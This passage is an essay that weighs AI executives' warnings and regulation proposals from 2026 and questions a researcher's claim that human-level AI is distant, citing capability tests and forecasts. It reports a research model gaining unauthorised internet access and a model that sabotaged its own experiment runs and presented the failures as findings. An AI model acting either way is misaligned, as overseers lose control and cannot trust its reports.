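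The artist and researcher Dejan Grba is more hostile still. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he argues that institutes with corporate leanings help the AI industry by spreading speculation about its products. But some of his criticisms have nothing to do with motive. He objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but not how it would come to exist, and Bostrom's defenders have to answer that objection whether or not his books help the industry.

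### The quarrel over the companies' warnings in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI asked for limits on it, and critics questioned their motives. The most prominent critic was David Sacks, a technology investor who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called it a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

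Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei proposed new legislation in November 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists the proposal's main measures. Companies would have to carry out risk assessments, accept independent audits and have evaluators working inside them. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

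Some of this would probably suit Anthropic, since a large company can afford an audit more easily than a start-up can. The effect of the waiting period is less clear. If it applied only to the strongest models, it would slow Anthropic down while weaker rivals caught up, but if it applied to everyone, it might help the leaders stay ahead. Sacks' charge is therefore plausible for parts of the plan and gives us a reason to read the details closely, but it isn't evidence about whether a model that helps to build its successor is dangerous.

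His better argument, made in October, is about the details of a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he said that some of the ideas might be reasonable for the true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Anyone can check this by estimating how many companies will pass the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who have no start-ups to protect, had already criticised a similar threshold in a 2023 American executive order for treating computing power as a measure of danger.

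When several AI companies called for limits at once, journalists drew opposite conclusions. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) believed the companies, because businesses usually fight restrictions and one that asks for them is speaking against its interest, like a roofer who says your roof is fine. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and added that the companies might just want to block new competitors. Established businesses have often welcomed rules that keep newcomers out, so the request alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

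The number of companies giving the warning doesn't help much either. In September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If four roofers who earn commission inspected your house separately and all condemned the roof, the chance that it was bad would rise only to about 29 per cent, and less if they had talked to each other first. The four companies are bitter rivals, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing, but they would all benefit if no new competitors appeared.

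The companies gain from seeming close to AGI, as Mason said of the people who build AI. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. That figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output, and it makes sense only if AI can do a very large share of human work. But a wish to impress investors doesn't explain why Amodei would also want the government to be able to block his company's models.

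Warning about AI may also hurt a company politically. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that politicians were losing patience with AI leaders and beginning to see them as a liability. A company that wanted only favourable treatment might have chosen a more reassuring message.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but still doesn't want him to set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. This seems the most sensible use of suspicion, because you can believe someone's warning and still look to others for solutions.

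Sacks also set the companies a test in September, when he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred letting people sue over harmful products to making companies seek approval. Tallinn had already answered the call to slow down in April, when he told Hsu that a company that slows down alone just drops out of the race and the others carry on without it.

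OpenAI has briefly stopped work on its own. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it reported that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. A company that pauses loses time while its rivals keep working, so a pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. These pauses suggest that OpenAI took a failure of control seriously, but they don't show that it expects extinction. A careful company might stop work after any bad security breach, and pausing for eleven days is far less drastic than quitting the race.

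In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Many of them probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, and some can see systems that the public can't. The letter makes it hard to believe that executives invented the fear to impress investors. But the signatories chose themselves, so it doesn't show what most employees think, and people who work on a technology may overestimate its importance.

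The letter also fits Tallinn's account of why executives admit the danger. He thinks many of them sincerely believe in it, but they also have a reason to admit it because talented staff believe in it and won't respect a boss who doesn't. He suggested that Mark Zuckerberg had to pay billions for researchers partly because Meta had been dismissive. If so, an executive's warning may be meant for the company's own staff, and it would be useful to the company even if investors hated it. Tallinn applied the same suspicion to people who dismiss the risk, some of whom have money at stake or have built a reputation on not being worried.

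Some of the people who give warnings have no AI product to sell. MIRI is one example, and Bareis and colleagues mention the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the prominent scientists who make the strongest claims. They may have other motives, since MIRI depends on donors who share its fears, and a famous scientist may enjoy being listened to. The best reason to doubt that companies made up the danger is that the argument is older than they are. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Tallinn became convinced in 2009, before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic existed, after reading the essays of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and meeting him. Companies may have found the argument useful since then, and an old argument can still be wrong.

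## Is human-level AI as distant as Mason said?

Mason told Hyperscale that AGI was "quite a long way away", and when Prestidge mentioned people who expected it within ten years, Mason said he didn't believe it. Whatever their motives, the people who said in 2024 that AGI was close might have been right. If Mason and Prestidge recorded the interview in November 2024, the ten years run until late 2034, so it is too early to say that he was mistaken. He seems not to have revised the forecast in public since.

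Many experts agreed with Mason. A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. In another survey, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events) gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2081.

### Clockwork, computers and antennas

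Mason argued that we know too little about ourselves for anyone to sensibly predict a human-like AGI. He began with what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. A scientist might explain completely how the brain tells red from green and still not know why seeing red feels like anything. Prestidge sympathised, having come away no wiser from a two-hour interview with a man who had studied consciousness for forty years.

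Mason then turned to metaphors for the brain. People used to describe it as clockwork, and they still say that the cogs are turning. Now they also say they are "processing" what they hear. He had told the Camdenist much the same in 2021. Silicon computing is our most advanced technology and the brain is the thing we understand least, so we assume that the brain must be like a computer and eventually forget that this is only a comparison.

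This is a fair warning, but some comparisons turn out to be accurate, such as the comparison of the heart to a pump. People who say the brain computes don't usually mean that it resembles a laptop. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes' motto that the brain is "a machine that runs an algorithm", and explains that he doesn't mean a classical computer. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and living cells might carry one out as well as silicon can. So it doesn't matter much that the brain looks, as Mason told Prestidge, like three pounds of "gray gloop".

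He also doubted that the brain stores memories. He said scans show activity, but nobody can point to the memory of his meeting Prestidge that day. He told the Camdenist that a full laptop overheats and that a brain holding every moment would explode. Perhaps, he said, we stream our memories from a collective consciousness, "like Netflix". He suggested to Prestidge that the brain might be an antenna that tunes into consciousness. But antennas and streaming services are technology too, so these are more metaphors of the kind he had warned about. Brains also don't need to hold every moment, since people forget most of them.

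The antenna idea is very speculative. A stroke in one part of the brain can take away a person's speech, and damage to another part can stop someone forming new memories, as we would expect if the brain does this work itself. The antenna idea could fit these cases too, since a broken radio also loses stations, but a theory that fits every result doesn't predict anything. Mason offered the idea as a possibility and admitted, "We don't have the evidence yet."

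His last reason was that the whole case for AGI assumes that consciousness suddenly appeared once matter became complex enough, and that enough silicon and wire will produce it again. He called this the "one free miracle", a phrase from the writer Terence McKenna. He raised the alternative that consciousness came before matter and has been guiding human evolution. He thought that building AGI would help us find out which is true.

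Earlier in the conversation, Mason told Prestidge that he had no way to prove she was conscious, and we would have the same trouble with a machine. Even if we knew that a very complex machine felt nothing, the reason might be that silicon is the wrong material, so we couldn't conclude that consciousness is older than matter.

Mason has a stronger case when he says that nobody has shown complexity to be enough. The Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland, in an interview with Thought Economics, argues that we don't know whether AI could be conscious or how to find out. Others are much surer, and Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* recalls the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had feelings. Google dismissed him for breaching confidentiality, but the essay points out that this doesn't settle whether he was wrong. By October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton,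 who has a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, was saying that AI had become conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*).

### Ability without experience

We can't tell from any of this when AI will match people at intellectual work. What AI can do, whether it works like a brain and whether it is conscious are separate questions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through millions of positions a second. No grandmaster plays that way, and hardly anyone thinks Deep Blue was conscious. Software can also cause harm without being conscious, as when a computer virus shuts down a hospital.

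Mason's reasons are about whether AI resembles a brain and whether it could be conscious. But if he meant AGI in the usual sense, his forecast was about what AI can do. He used the term in two senses, first describing AGI as AI that becomes "just as good as humans", then a few minutes later treating the case for it as a claim that machines will become conscious. If AGI has to be conscious, we may never be able to check his forecast.

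Mason came close to drawing the distinction when he asked whether humanoid robots could "just be zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is a being that acts exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. A zombie engineer could design a computer chip, or a weapon, as well as a conscious one. But Mason went on to say that robots without consciousness might never become human-like. His doctoral research is about robots and the public, so he naturally cares about likeness to humans, but whether a machine can do the job matters more to someone whose job is at risk.

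Engineers can sometimes build a thing before they understand it. In an interview published by the Poggio Lab, the interviewer repeats the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio's comparison of AI to electricity after Volta but before Maxwell. Between Volta's battery in 1800 and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, people built electric motors and ran telegraph lines across continents. But the interview also partly supports Mason, because the interviewee thinks a better understanding of brains would be very helpful to AI models.

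Mason could also argue that some abilities depend on experience. Perhaps a mathematician has to feel that an idea is promising before spending a year on it, and a machine that feels nothing would get stuck. That might be true, and we can test it by looking for abilities where machines stop improving. But if we don't know what human intelligence requires, we have reason to allow for a wide range of dates for human-level AI, and we can't be confident that it is more than ten years away.

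### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematics was a good place to look for such a limit. In December 2024, around the time of Mason's interview, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions.

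Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had given such a result only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. By October AI had solved hundreds more open problems. So either AI can do original mathematics without conscious experience, or it has some. Either way, our ignorance about consciousness didn't prevent this progress.

The evidence on office work is more mixed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. By that limited standard, he thought Anthropic's newest model was "almost" AGI. He calls it "jagged" because it often matches experts but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Anthropic gave him access before the launch, which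 let him test the model at length but was also a favour that could have influenced his judgement.

The research group Epoch AI found plenty of those gaps when it gave leading models some of its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, which Hong and colleagues counted as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

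In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including newer versions of October's two leaders. Again, none met the standard expected of Epoch's staff, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

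These results are fair evidence that AGI hadn't arrived by November 2026, but they give much less support to Mason's forecast that it would take more than ten years. When Epoch's Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task, but he still expected that to change by the end of the decade.

### How the forecasters did

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive. On 10 November 2026 its forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent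 chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This was a sudden change. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model.

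A model whose forecast was so far off in August could be wrong again. METR's estimate was also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and it covered only one company. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that there might be errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The simpler methods they tried, most of which just extended recent trends, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

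Their predictions have so far been somewhat too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Other forecasters have been moving towards their view. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reported in the spring that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

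Todd's comparison of forecasts is more awkward for Mason. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd says a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

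Todd has a stake in this, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of falling for the chief executives' hype. But he publishes the forecasts he got wrong. He expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. He adds that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment.

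Some examples support Mason too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the loudest public predictions, and by August four of the five it could settle had failed. Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, would join the workforce that year. Five cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and a failed forecast may be only a few months early. By April 2026, coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

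Earlier pioneers' predictions were off by much more. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site collects only predictions its editors consider wrong or still open, so we can't use it to judge how often builders are right. But anyone who remembered these predictions had good reason to be sceptical in 2024.

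The builders' more recent forecasts have held up better. The reader who commented on Todd's essay also complained about Dario Amodei, who had said in about the summer of 2023 that something very like AGI was two or three years away. Three years later, Mollick called a model from Amodei's company "almost" AGI. Amodei was probably too optimistic, and he may well have had the motive Mason suspected, but he was much closer on what AI can do at a computer than the experts who expected to wait decades.
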